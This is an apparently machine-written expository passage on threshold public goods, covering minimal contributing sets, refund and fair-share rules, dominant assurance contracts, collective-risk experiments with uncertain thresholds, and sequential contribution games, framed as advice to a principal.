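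These results are evidence against Olson's prediction that a large group will fail to provide even a small amount of a public good. They don't contradict the large-group theorems, because the games had no threshold. In a linear game, every contribution is certain to add a little to the fund, so its effect doesn't depend on a chance of being decisive that shrinks as the group grows. A purely self-interested player should give nothing in a group of eight or a group of 100. Players gave something in both, which is evidence about their motives, but the theorems' limit on how many people can be influential holds whatever those motives are.

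A linear game also rewards partial success, unlike a threshold game. If the large groups had needed to contribute half their money before anyone benefited, even their highest first-round average, 39%, would have produced nothing. Players might well have given more with a target to aim for, but a linear experiment can't show whether they would.

These experiments help an adviser better forecast what the others will do, including how their behavior will change. Suppose that 100 people each choose whether to contribute, that 30 must do so, and that each person values the good at 5 times the cost of contributing. If each of the others contributes with a probability of 30%, the chance of being decisive is about 9%. That is too low to justify contributing out of self-interest, but for someone who counts everybody equally, the expected benefit is more than 40 times the cost. If the contribution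 rate then falls to 10%, as contributions tend to fall over repeated rounds, the chance of being decisive drops below one in ten million, and the same person should stop contributing unless something leads the others to resume.

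## Naming who must contribute, and guaranteeing refunds

When the members of a group can talk before they act, they can choose who will contribute instead of leaving it to chance. They can agree on a minimal contributing set, a list of exactly as many contributors as the threshold requires, so that the good depends on every person named.

In *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983) tested how talking beforehand affects whether small groups provide a public good. Each member received money and chose privately whether to give it towards the good, which the experimenters supplied only if a preset number of people gave. Groups that could talk worked out how many contributors they needed and named who would give. Every one of these groups got the good, with almost no wasted contributions. Groups that couldn't talk fell short 35%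 of the time, and slightly over half of those that succeeded had more contributors than they needed.

The same researchers and Randy Simmons later ran a version of the game in which, according to Ledyard, seven people had $5 each. If at least three gave up their $5 (or at least five, in other groups), all seven received $10. A contributor ended with $10 if the group succeeded and nothing if it failed, while someone who kept the money ended with $15 or $5. Under these rules, 51% of people gave when the group needed three contributors, and 64% gave when it needed five.

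If people chose independently at those two rates, and half the groups needed three contributors and half needed five, about 35% of the groups would fall short and 57% of the successful ones would have too many contributors. In 1983, the groups that couldn't talk had almost exactly these results. The match may be partly luck, but it suggests that those groups did no better than if their seven members had each chosen at random at those rates.

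### Why a named person has a reason to contribute

In the seven-person game, giving costs a player half of what the good is worth to them, so a self-interested player should give only if the chance of being decisive is above 50%. If everyone else contributes independently with the same probability, that chance never exceeds 33%, so the player should keep the $5. But if the player is on a list of three and the other two are sure to give, the player ends with $10 by giving and only $5 by keeping their money. The list therefore selects one of the equilibria with exactly k contributors.

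van de Kragt and colleagues called the essential property "criticalness": each named person's contribution is critical and each of them knows it. Their data also indicated that naming made people feel less at risk and less torn between conflicting norms. They acknowledged that contributing is not a dominant strategy, because a named person loses $5 if another one drops out. Each has to expect the others to be reasonable too.

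The longer the list, the more reliable the others on it must be. If each of k named people contributes with probability r, and nobody off the list contributes, the other k − 1 all contribute with probability r^(k−1). Contributing is worthwhile when this exceeds the cost ratio c/b, so r must be above (c/b)^(1/(k−1)). At the experiment's stakes, that is 71% for a list of three and 84% for a list of five. On a list of 500, like the fishery's, each person must be almost certain to contribute. Van de Kragt and colleagues agreed that unreasonable people are a bigger problem in larger groups, but argued that groups can adapt to reduce it.

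A list also makes forecasting easier. Rapoport (1985), in *Provision of Public Goods and the MCS Experimental Paradigm*, worked out a player's best policy in this experiment under several assumptions about the other players, including that they fall into subsets, each with its own probability of contributing. Naming creates two such subsets, so an adviser can forecast the named and unnamed members separately instead of guessing one rate for everybody.

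We can't tell from the 1983 experiment how much of the improvement came from naming, because the groups that named contributors were also the ones that talked. Communication is one of only two factors that Ledyard found to have a strong and well-documented positive effect on contributions. In a 1977 experiment by Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee that had no threshold, 71% of people contributed when they could communicate and 31% when they couldn't, so talking evidently increases contributions even when no one is named as a contributor. But goodwill alone would probably have produced too many contributors, so the near absence of waste in 1983 is the better evidence that naming mattered.

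*Making a positive difference* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan, 2023) reviews several studies in which people respond to how critical their contribution is. But people can misjudge this. Norbert Kerr found in 1989 that people assume one contribution matters less in a larger group, even when the experimenter has adjusted the threshold and the others' contribution rate so that it matters no less. A named person in a large group may therefore need an adviser to explain that the good will be lost if they drop out.

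### Drawing up the list

The organiser first has to find k, the number of contributors needed. If the seven firms on a river need three of them to treat their waste and the organiser names only two, both spend their money for nothing. If the organiser names four and all four comply, none of them is decisive, although the organiser may have told each firm that it was.

Choosing the names is harder, because contributors end up worse off than everyone else. Each member would rather be left off the list, and if the group can't agree on who pays, it has no list. A lottery treats everyone alike. In the seven-person game with three contributors, each player can expect about $12.86 before the draw, compared with $5 if nobody gives. Someone picked this way may refuse, so the organiser can limit the draw to volunteers, as in the arrangement that Battaglini and Palfrey analysed. They proved that in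 a large group this arrangement is close to the best that any organisation can do without compulsion or payments, though it still fails if too few people volunteer.

The organiser could instead pick the people with the lowest costs or the largest benefits. Whether a named person should contribute depends on the ratio of their cost to their benefit. On a list of three, someone whose cost is a fifth of their benefit should contribute if each of the others is at least 45% likely to contribute, but someone whose cost is four-fifths of their benefit needs that likelihood to be at least 89%. The people with the lowest ratios therefore make the most reliable list. However, members who know that the organiser chooses this way have a reason to exaggerate their costs, and if the group faces the same problem every year, the honest ones contribute every time.

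Everyone must then know who is on the list, and know that the others know. Privately telling a firm that it is one of three isn't enough, because the firm can't tell whether the other six received the same message. An adviser to all seven firms might even be tempted to send it to all of them, which could secure a clean river, but only by deceiving every firm. A public list lets each firm check who else has been named.

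The last difficulty is that an exact list fails if any firm on it doesn't contribute. If each of three named firms is 90% likely to contribute, all three will do so only 73% of the time. The table shows the effect of naming more firms than are needed. As before, a self-interested firm contributes only if its chance of being decisive is above 20%.

| Firms named (three needed) | Chance that the river stays clean | A named firm's chance of being decisive | Advice to a self-interested named firm |
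|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 81% | Treat |
| 4 | 95% | 24% | Treat |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | Don't treat |
| 6 | 99.9% | 0.8% | Don't treat |

One reserve is clearly worth having here, but a second removes the self-interested reason to contribute, and if the firms act on that, the 99% figure no longer holds. A firm that counts the benefit to all seven equally would still treat its waste on a list of five, though not on a list of six. The trade-off is sharper when firms are more reliable, because they need a reserve less and adding one does more to weaken each firm's reason to contribute. If each firm is 99% reliable, an exact list of three works 97% of the time, and adding a single reserve cuts each firm's chance of being decisive to 3%.

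Calling on a reserve only after a firm drops out partly solves this. The reserve is then decisive, but the firm it replaces loses little by leaving. If the other two are reliable, a self-interested firm will stay on the list only if the chance that the reserve fails to step in is more than one in five. A deposit that a firm forfeits by dropping out works better. On the list of five, a named firm's expected benefit from treatment is only 0.24 and its cost is 1, so a deposit of about 0.76 makes up the difference.

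### Refunds and enforced shares

Groups too large or scattered to agree on who must contribute can change the payment rules instead. A player may keep the $5 for fear of wasting it on a failed effort, or in the hope of getting the good for free. Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, removed these motives one at a time. In one version of the game, contributors got their $5 back if the group fell short. In the other, called "fair share", people who kept their $5 received only $5 more if the group succeeded, so they ended with the same $10 as contributors.

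The table gives the effect of contributing on a player's own payoff under each rule, followed by the percentage of people who contributed.

| Rule | Lost cause | Pivotal | Redundant | Contributed: three needed | Contributed: five needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −$5 | +$5 | −$5 | 51% | 64% |
| Refund | $0 | +$5 | −$5 | 61% | 65% |
| Fair share | −$5 | +$5 | $0 | 86% | 93% |

Dawes and colleagues ran the comparison three times and concluded that the refund did no better than the standard game, while the fair-share rule raised contributions significantly. They had expected this because a refund that convinces people that others will contribute also gives them more reason to keep their own money and expect to get the good anyway. Under the fair-share rule, the only remaining reason to hold back is doubt that others will contribute, so confidence in them removes it.

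The decision rule supports their reasoning. With a refund at these stakes, a self-interested player should contribute only if being pivotal is more likely than being redundant. When the group needs three contributors and each of the others gives with probability 61%, the player is pivotal 13% of the time and redundant 83% of the time, so keeping the money is much better. When the group needs five and the others give with probability 65%, the two chances are almost equal, at 33% and 32%. A refund is therefore most useful where the group needs nearly everyone. But self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because 61% of players gave in the first case, where a self-interested player should have kept the money. Dawes and colleagues also found that players' expectations of each other only partly supported their account, and thought other motives played a part.

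Other evidence is more favorable to refunds. Ledyard reports that Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker found in 1988 that refunds had a significant effect in an experiment where people played repeatedly and could contribute any part of their money. The fair-share rule had a larger effect than refunds in the 1986 experiment, but it requires someone with the power to collect from people who didn't volunteer.

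### Letting people choose how much to pay

In 1989, Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analysed a more flexible refund rule, which economists call the provision-point mechanism. People pledge whatever they like. The organiser supplies the good if the pledges cover its cost and refunds everyone if they don't.

Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a good that costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. If each pledges $80, nobody gains by changing their pledge, because a smaller one would lose the good and a larger one would be wasted. The same is true if eight people pledge $100 and two pledge nothing, so the rule doesn't determine who pays how much. It also doesn't determine whether the group succeeds. If everyone pledges $50, the total is $300 short, and nobody would add $300 for something worth $100 to them.

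Bagnoli and Lipman ruled out some equilibria as implausible and predicted that people would provide the good efficiently. According to List and Lucking-Riley (2002), Bagnoli and Michael McKee confirmed this experimentally in 1991. Ledyard adds that contributions in their experiment rose with repetition, whereas they usually fall in games without a threshold. Larger groups contributed less, especially in the early rounds, and Bagnoli and McKee suspected that these groups find it harder to settle on one of the many ways to divide the cost.

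Organisers must also decide what to do with money pledged beyond the target. Marks and Croson (1998), in *Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good*, compared three rules and found that groups reached an equilibrium more often when nobody got the excess back. This may be because people aim more carefully at the target when overshooting costs them money. But when Gerstmeier, Oezcelik and Tolksdorf (2023) tested two rebate rules for crowdfunding, both raised pledges compared with the usual all-or-nothing model. Suppose three people pledge $100, $80 and $40 towards a target of $180. Under the first rule, a proportional rebate, each pays about 82% of their pledge. Under the second, a "bid cap", the organiser lowers the highest payments until the total matches the target, so the three pay $70, $70 and $40. Only people who pledged enough received a reward in this experiment,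 so it is weak evidence about goods that people can enjoy without paying.

### Paying people whose pledge fails

Refunds ensure that backers lose no money if a project fails to reach its target, but they don't make pledging attractive. Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, offers such refunds. The economist Alexander Tabarrok pointed out in Marginal Revolution's *Better Crowdfunding* (2021) that a good project there can still fail because each backer expects the others not to pledge.

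Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrated the difficulty with a town that needs a dike six feet high to hold back a flood. Even a resident who would never knowingly free ride may stay at home, believing that the others won't come. If the mayor promises that work will start only when enough people turn up, nobody risks wasted effort, but people can still free ride. If the mayor requires everyone in town to agree, free riding becomes impossible, since anyone who refuses loses the dike too. Even then, the town may fail, because once two people have refused, no one else can change the outcome by changing their own answer. With 25 residents, over 33 million combinations of yes and no are equilibria, and the town gets its dike in only one of them.

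Tabarrok's solution, which he called a dominant assurance contract, was to pay people who agree to a contract that then fails. In the $800 example, suppose the organiser offers each of the ten people a contract to pay $80 if all ten agree. If anyone refuses, the organiser pays $5 to each person who agreed.

| | The other nine all agree | At least one of the others refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from agreeing | $20 | $5 |
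| Payoff from refusing | $0 | $0 |

Agreeing is better in both columns, so an adviser can recommend it without predicting what the others will do. If all ten follow the advice, the organiser pays no bonuses.

This works only because the contract requires everyone to agree. If it needed nine of the ten, a person who expected the other nine to agree would do better to refuse and enjoy the good without paying. The bonus would still prevent an outcome in which nobody agrees, but the group would again have to settle who pays. Requiring everyone also has a drawback. If each person has a 1% chance of refusing, perhaps by mistake or because the good is worth less than $80 to them, all members of a group of ten agree about 90% of the time, compared with 37% for a group of a hundred and almost never for a group of a thousand. Tabarrok noted that a very small bonus limits the organiser's losses from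 such refusals, but the good still isn't provided.

A bonus can also be too large. *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (2016) describes a version in which people pledge any amount and, if the campaign fails, share a fixed bonus pool in proportion to their pledges. In the $800 example, the good is worth $200 more than it costs. With a bonus pool of $100, nobody pledges more than about $89 in equilibrium, because at that point they gain as much from the bonus as from success. With a pool of $200, the limit is $80, so the only equilibrium is an equal split, leaving no argument over who pays more. With a pool of $300, the limit falls to about $73. Ten such pledges can't reach $800, so there is no equilibrium in which people choose definite amounts.

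In experiments, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas tested several kinds of bonus and found that those designed to encourage early pledges nearly doubled the rate of successful campaigns. The bonuses cost little and paid for themselves, even after counting the campaigns that failed. *Breaking Ground* (Marginal Revolution, August 2026) reported the team's experiment on the holdout problem, in which a buyer needs several owners to sell and an owner can earn more by refusing. By the second half of the sessions, a bonus had raised the number of sales by 35% and nearly doubled how often enough owners agreed. Tabarrok designed the mechanism and helped to test it, so experiments by other researchers would be useful.

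A harder problem is that organisers rarely know what a good is worth to each person. Tabarrok analysed a case in which each person's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and is known only to them. Even if the good costs nothing to produce, the most profitable contract requires about half the people to accept, and it succeeds only half the time. The organiser's expected profit depends on the chance that exactly the required number accept, because only then is each accepter decisive. As with the coin-tossing voters, this chance falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the group's size.

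Ten thousand people would value the good at about 5,000 in total, but Tabarrok's formula gives an expected profit of only about 20. (He wrote that profit rises in proportion to the number of people, but in his formula it rises with the square root of that number.) If the good cost 100 to produce, or 2% of its value, the most profitable contract would succeed only about 2% of the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* likewise argues that such contracts can't raise much money unless the organiser can identify many people who value the good above some minimum. These contracts therefore suit a small group of property owners with similar interests much better than a whole city.

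### When the contribution is restraint

An organiser can hold money until a campaign ends and then return it, but a boat owner who has stayed in port for a season can't get the season back. The nearest equivalent to a refund is an agreement that takes effect only when enough owners have signed. Nobody then risks holding back alone, but each owner still has to keep the promise afterwards.

Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, proposes that people agree in advance to lose something if they break a promise. In his example, two suspects will each serve one year if neither confesses and five if both do. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. If they agree beforehand that anyone who confesses will serve six extra years, each does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. The penalty only has to exceed the most anyone could gain by breaking the promise,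 and nobody incurs it if the agreement works.

In the commons with a thousand actors, an actor always gains 0.995 by taking instead of restraining, so a penalty of 1 is enough to deter taking. If the contract takes effect only when all thousand sign, an actor who signs gains 4 if everyone else signs and loses nothing if they don't. But a single refusal cancels the contract for everyone. A pledge by AI developers to hold back only if all their rivals do would have the same weakness.

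The contract could instead take effect at 600 signatures, which would create a threshold that this commons otherwise lacks. Each signatory would then gain 2. If exactly 600 had signed and one withdrew, the contract would lapse, everyone would go back to taking, and the one who withdrew would gain nothing. An adviser who could never honestly recommend restraint to a self-interested actor in this commons can now recommend signing, provided that someone will enforce the penalty and the actor is among the 600 whose signatures the contract needs. The other 400 would gain 3 each without signing, so the group still has to decide which 400 will be left out of the contract.

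## When nobody knows where the threshold lies

A list of named contributors works only if the organiser knows how many contributions the group needs, and for many shared resources nobody does. Many fish species, for example, can't recover once their population falls below a critical size, but biologists can't say what that size is.

Suppose a group needs exactly 150 units of restraint and already has 149. The next unit will certainly be decisive, so it is worth supplying whenever the benefit b exceeds the cost c. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 100 to 200. The average threshold is still 150, but the next unit is decisive only if the threshold is exactly 150, a 1 in 101 chance. The unit is now worth supplying only if b is more than 101 times c.

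The same is true of every unit from the 100th to the 200th, since each adds about 1% to the chance of success. Within that range the game becomes additive, like the linear commons, and a self-interested actor with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5 should take.

In general, if the threshold is equally likely to be any of m values, and the group's total is within that range, one more unit pays for itself when

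m < b/c.

A principal who also counts the benefit to others can contribute over a much wider range, because the whole group's gain then replaces b.

### When more doubt brings more contributions

Uncertainty about the threshold doesn't always reduce contributions. Nitzan and Romano (1990), in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, studied people who contribute towards a good before they know its cost. If they knew the cost, they could raise exactly that amount in equilibrium. When the cost is uncertain, they often raise too little in every equilibrium. For some patterns of uncertainty, even the slightest doubt causes this, and a large enough doubt always does.

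But McBride points out that in Nitzan and Romano's model people often pay more when uncertainty rises slightly, to cover the higher costs now possible. McBride reports that Suleiman found much the same in *Provision of step-level public goods under uncertainty* (1997) when every threshold within a range is equally likely.

McBride's own model gives each actor a yes-or-no choice. Let f(x) be the probability that the threshold is exactly x. If C actors contribute, each of them is decisive with probability f(C), and an outsider who joined would be decisive with probability f(C + 1). So C is an equilibrium when

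f(C) ≥ c/b ≥ f(C + 1).

Contributions stop where the probability curve for the threshold drops below c/b, the ratio of the cost of contributing to the benefit of the good. A wider range of possible thresholds flattens the curve, making middling thresholds less likely and high ones more likely. More people then contribute if the good is valuable enough to keep c/b below the flattened curve, but nobody contributes if c/b is above the whole curve.

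McBride's experiment used groups of five, in which contributing cost 1. If the players know that three contributions are needed, there is an equilibrium in which exactly three contribute, whether the good is worth 3 or 6 to each of them. If the number needed is equally likely to be anything from one to five, each player has a one in five chance of being decisive whatever the others do, so an adviser to one of them would not need to forecast the others' choices. That chance is too low when the good is worth 3, so nobody should contribute, but high enough when it is worth 6, so all five should.

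The experiment gave this theory only modest support. In later rounds, when the good was worth 3, contributions were about seven percentage points higher with a known threshold. When it was worth 6, they were slightly higher with the widest range. But in the seven sessions where the range changed partway through, contributions moved as predicted in four and in the opposite direction in three. Only 65% of individual decisions matched the decision rule. Because the players' willingness to contribute rose only gradually with their chance of being decisive, a chance of one in five may have attracted few contributions even where it was high enough to make contributing worthwhile.

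He also notes that a group may prefer not to learn more about its threshold. In his game, if the good is worth 6 and the number of contributors needed could be anywhere from one to five, all five contribute and each nets 5. If they learn that three are enough but can't agree on which three, they go back to contributing by chance, in a mixed equilibrium where each nets only about 4.8 on average. If they can agree, the average is 5.4, so in this case the information helps only a group that can settle who contributes.

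### The collective-risk game

Most experiments on unknown thresholds concern avoiding a loss, with climate change as the usual motivation. They build on the collective-risk game, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008. Six players receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and nobody gets this money back. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, they lose all of it with a probability they know from the start.

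Milinski and colleagues tested three levels of risk, with ten groups at each level. Five groups reached the target when the risk of loss was 90%, one did when it was 50%, and none did when it was 10%.

Not all of these failures were mistakes. A player who gives a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20. A player who gives nothing in a group that fails keeps an average of €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. An adviser to the whole group should therefore have recommended reaching the target at the highest risk and keeping the money at the lowest. The five failures at 90% do need explaining. Those groups knew exactly where the threshold was, but they had no means of discussing a plan. Later groups that could exchange proposals did much better.

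### Doubt about the threshold and doubt about the damage

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, compared uncertainty about how much a group must do to prevent a disaster with uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be. They put 400 students into groups of ten, and each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, each member lost €15.

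Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. The table shows group averages, with ten groups in each row.

| What the players knew | Proposed target | Total pledged | Total contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 |
| Threshold 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 |
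| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 |
| Both uncertain | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 |

When the threshold was uncertain, groups proposed and pledged more than when it was known, but contributed about half as much. With a known threshold, 98% of players gave at least what they had pledged, compared with 18% when only the threshold was uncertain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

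The decision rule explains the contrast. If the threshold is 150 chips and everybody gives 15, each player pays €6 and gets €0.75 of it back directly, so taking part costs €5.25. Anyone who drops out saves that amount but is certain to cause the loss. Dropping out isn't worthwhile if the loss is €15, or even if it is sure to be only €10. Each player is still decisive when the damage is uncertain, so the advice stays the same as long as the expected loss is above €5.25.

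When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each €1 chip a player adds within that range raises the group's chance of reaching it by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the player, who also gets €0.05 back directly, so the chip returns €0.20 to the player and €2 to the ten players combined. They would all be better off if together they contributed 200 chips, but each gains by holding back.

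Two groups failed when the threshold was known to be 150. In each, one player gave far less than they had pledged, which is the usual risk when a group has no contributors to spare.

### How narrow the range has to be

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) calculates where cooperation should break down. An extra €1 chip costs its giver €0.95 after the direct return and is worth €15 divided by the width of the range. So full cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the range is narrower than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. This is the earlier condition, m < b/c, applied to the paper's game.

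They tested five ranges, all centred on 150, again with ten groups each.

| Threshold | Value to the giver of the better odds from one more chip | Result | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 if it is the last one needed | 8 groups avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 groups were certain to avoid the loss, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
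| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | No group avoided the loss | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | No group avoided the loss | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | One group had a 7% chance of avoiding the loss, and the others had none | 18% |

The collapse came between ranges of 10 and 20 chips, as the theory predicted. The results in the first and last rows are identical to those from 2012, so they apparently come from the same groups and aren't a replication. The three rows between them are new evidence, and fairly strong, because few theories of group behaviour predict such a sudden change at a specific point. The theory was less accurate about amounts. It predicted that nobody would contribute anything beyond the dividing line, but many players still gave their ten cheap chips.

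The line depends on the stakes. A loss of €150 would have moved it to about 158 chips, and self-interested players could have sustained full cooperation at every range tested. An adviser should therefore compare the width of the range with b/c for the problem at hand, rather than reuse this experiment's figure of 15.8.

### When even the odds are unknown

A group may not know how likely each possible threshold is, which economists call ambiguity. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) tested this with a version of Milinski's game. Players could propose group targets, and a group that fell short of the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money.

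Ten groups knew that the threshold was €120. Another ten knew that it was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from zero to €240. For the last ten, a student in another room, who didn't know why they were doing it, had distributed 52 balls among those 13 values however they liked. A ball drawn after the game set the threshold.

| | Average total contributed | Lowest and highest group totals | Groups that gave at least €120 |
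|---|---|---|---|
| Known threshold | €121 | €120 to €126 | 10 |
| Known odds | €101 | €58 to €122 | 2 |
| Unknown odds | €83 | €26 to €118 | 0 |

The €101 total, down from €121, is close to what a good adviser to the whole group would have recommended, so the drop need not mean that cooperation failed. When the threshold could be as high as €240, the group's expected earnings were highest at a total of €100, because beyond that point the players had too little money left to be worth protecting. In theory, self-interested players would have stopped at €40 or less, so these groups were much more cooperative than predicted.

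The further drop to €83 is harder to interpret. When Dannenberg and colleagues adjusted for each group's proposals and first-round contributions, the gap between known and unknown odds was small enough to be due to chance, though they consider ambiguity especially harmful. They did find that groups without a clear target depended heavily on a good start. Among players who didn't know the odds, 40% said they had given less than they planned because others gave little, compared with 3% of those with a known threshold.

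An adviser facing an ambiguous threshold still has to estimate the odds, and should tell the principal that they are estimates. According to Dannenberg and colleagues, a purely self-interested player should gamble and contribute little under most plausible estimates.

### Learning more partway through

In real cases, people often get information about a threshold after they have begun to contribute, so Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave some groups an unexpected warning after the fifth of ten rounds. The game, played in dollars, was almost the same as Dannenberg's, and the threshold could at first be anything from $0 to $240.

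| Information about the threshold | Average total contributed | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 | $124 | 61% |

The narrower warning clearly raised contributions, but its effect on the chance of success was not statistically significant, with only ten groups per row. The wider warning had no reliable effect on contributions or the chance of success.

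The chances in the last column are hard to compare, however, because narrowing the range also rules out low thresholds. A total of $101 has a 42% chance of being enough if the threshold could be anywhere from zero to $240, but only about a 24% chance if the range is $84 to $156. A group can therefore give more after a warning and still have a lower chance of reaching the threshold than it thought it had before.

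Even after the narrower warning, only two groups in ten reached the $132 that would have made them safe. Hurlstone and colleagues found this worrying, since $22 from each player would have been enough, but selfish players have reason to give only about $125 in total. If each player has given $20, one more dollar from one of them raises the chance of success by about four percentage points, which is worth $0.75 to someone with $18 at risk. Keeping the dollar is worth $0.55 on average, because there is an even chance of losing 90% of it. As the total rises, giving another dollar becomes worth less and keeping it becomes worth more, until the two are equal at about $125. The groups gave an average of $124, almost exactly what good advice to six selfish players would have produced, whereas good advice to the group would have been to give $132.

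### What the information is worth to one actor

*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) works out how much an actor should pay to learn the threshold. Information has value to an actor only if it could change what they do, so its value depends on how likely they are to be decisive at each possible threshold.

Suppose that 99 others will contribute, and that the threshold is equally likely to be 100 or 200. If contributing costs 1 and the benefit of reaching the threshold is 5, an uninformed actor should contribute, for an expected gain of 1.5. An informed actor contributes only if the threshold is 100, for an expected gain of 2. Learning the threshold is worth the difference of 0.5, because it has an even chance of saving a wasted contribution of 1. If the benefit were only 1.5, an uninformed actor should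 keep the money. Learning the threshold would then be worth 0.25, because it has an even chance of leading to a contribution that gains 0.5. Fernández Domingos and colleagues proved that the value of learning the threshold can never exceed the cost of contributing.

They then simulated a population whose members copy whichever strategies earn most. Information about the threshold made groups more successful when it was cheap and less successful when it was expensive. When buyers shared what they learned, groups began to cooperate at lower levels of risk. False information spreading through a network did serious harm. These results come from a model in which informed players follow a simple fixed rule, but there is some evidence from people too. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Xu and Stangenberg, in which groups provided a good more often when members could pay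 to learn its threshold, and more often still when others could see who had paid.

Information about the damage can also matter, despite the 2012 result. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty*, simulated players who pay to learn the risk of loss and contribute only if it exceeds a level they are willing to tolerate. These players made groups more successful when that level was low, but when it was high, groups did worse than if nobody could learn the risk. Learning the risk could give a self-interested player a reason to stop contributing if it might turn out to be slight, but in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment even the smallest possible loss justified contributing.

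### Telling a principal what the new estimate means

Suppose a principal's benefit is 15 times the cost of contributing, the threshold could be any of 100 values, and a study could reduce these to 30. The study won't change the advice to a self-interested principal, because 30 is still more than 15. A second study that reduced the range to 10 values would, if the other actors also learned the result and were likely to contribute enough to bring the total within that range. An adviser should compare the number of values a study would leave with the ratio of benefit to cost before recommending that anyone pay for the research.

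Precise information can also end contributions that were worthwhile before. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 boats in a fishery are holding back, and that the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 300 to 800. The fishery is worth 5 to each owner, and holding back costs 1. An owner who is holding back has a 1 in 501 chance of being decisive. That chance is too small to justify the cost for a selfish owner, but an owner who counts all 1,000 owners equally expects holding back to create a benefit of about 10.

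Then a survey establishes the exact number. Unless it is 500, no single owner's restraint makes a difference. So for 500 of the 501 possible results, even the most public-spirited owner would have no reason to hold back alone. If all the owners acted on that, they would lose the fishery even if 400 boats would have been enough.

The adviser can't honestly hide the survey from a principal to keep the boat in port. But a target can be out of reach in two ways. If 1,100 boats must hold back and the fishery has only 1,000, no agreement can save it, and telling the truth spares 500 owners a useless sacrifice. Dannenberg and colleagues likewise point out that when a group has fallen too far behind to reach its target, the best response is to stop contributing. If 700 boats must hold back and only 500 do, the target is out of reach only as long as 200 other owners go on fishing. An adviser who reports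 only that the present effort will fail leaves out what the principal could do, which is to stop holding back alone and sign an agreement that takes effect at 700 boats. If 400 are enough, the owners need a list of which 400 will hold back.

Groups coordinate much better around a single figure, so an adviser may also be tempted to give one when the evidence supports only a range. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that this is why climate negotiators wanted a threshold, and that they wanted it from scientists because a number chosen by politicians would not have been credible. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, a group that aims for 150 has about an even chance of failing, and its members should know that before they contribute. Telling them the chance of success at each total is more honest than giving a single figure.

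If the range can't be narrowed enough, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts members' trade with non-members in the substances it controls. A country that expects the others to take part then has a reason to join, even if nobody knows how much damage the ozone layer can withstand.

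## Moving first or last

In most of the groups so far, members had to act at the same time and guess what the others would do. When members act in turn and can see earlier choices, an actor can often work out whether it is decisive. Suppose five actors choose one after another, in full view, and the group needs three contributions. Contributing costs 1, the good is worth 5 to each actor, and everyone knows these numbers and the order of play.

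We can solve this game by working backward from the last actor. The fifth actor contributes only if exactly two others have, since otherwise the good is already secure or out of reach. The fourth can predict this, so if two have contributed, the fourth refuses and leaves the last contribution to the fifth. If only one has, the fourth contributes, because the group now needs both of them. The same reasoning applies to the earlier actors, so each actor contributes if the number of contributions still needed equals the number of actors who have yet to choose, including that actor, and otherwise refuses.

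The first actor refuses because five actors, including itself, have yet to move and only three contributions are needed. The second refuses because four actors remain and three contributions are still needed. When the third moves, three actors remain and three contributions are needed, so each of the last three is decisive and contributes. Rapoport (1997), in *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form*, gives the general result that in a group of N that needs k contributors, the first N − k refuse and the last k contribute.

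The five actors net 22 in total. If they had all randomized their choices at the same time, even the better mixed equilibrium would have produced the good only 91% of the time, with an average net total of about 18.9. Moving in turn settles who contributes without a list or a lottery, though the first two to move contribute nothing.

### One mistake or one unseen move

This solution can tolerate an extra contribution but not a missing one. If the first actor contributes by mistake, the third can refuse and the group still gets the good. If the third refuses by mistake, the last two can't make up three contributions, so they keep their money and the group doesn't get the good. As with an exact list of three, the group gets the good only 73% of the time if each of the three contributors is 90% reliable.

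An unseen move can do the same damage. If the third actor contributes but the fourth believes the third refused, the fourth concludes that contributing is pointless and refuses too, so the third loses 1 and gets nothing in return.

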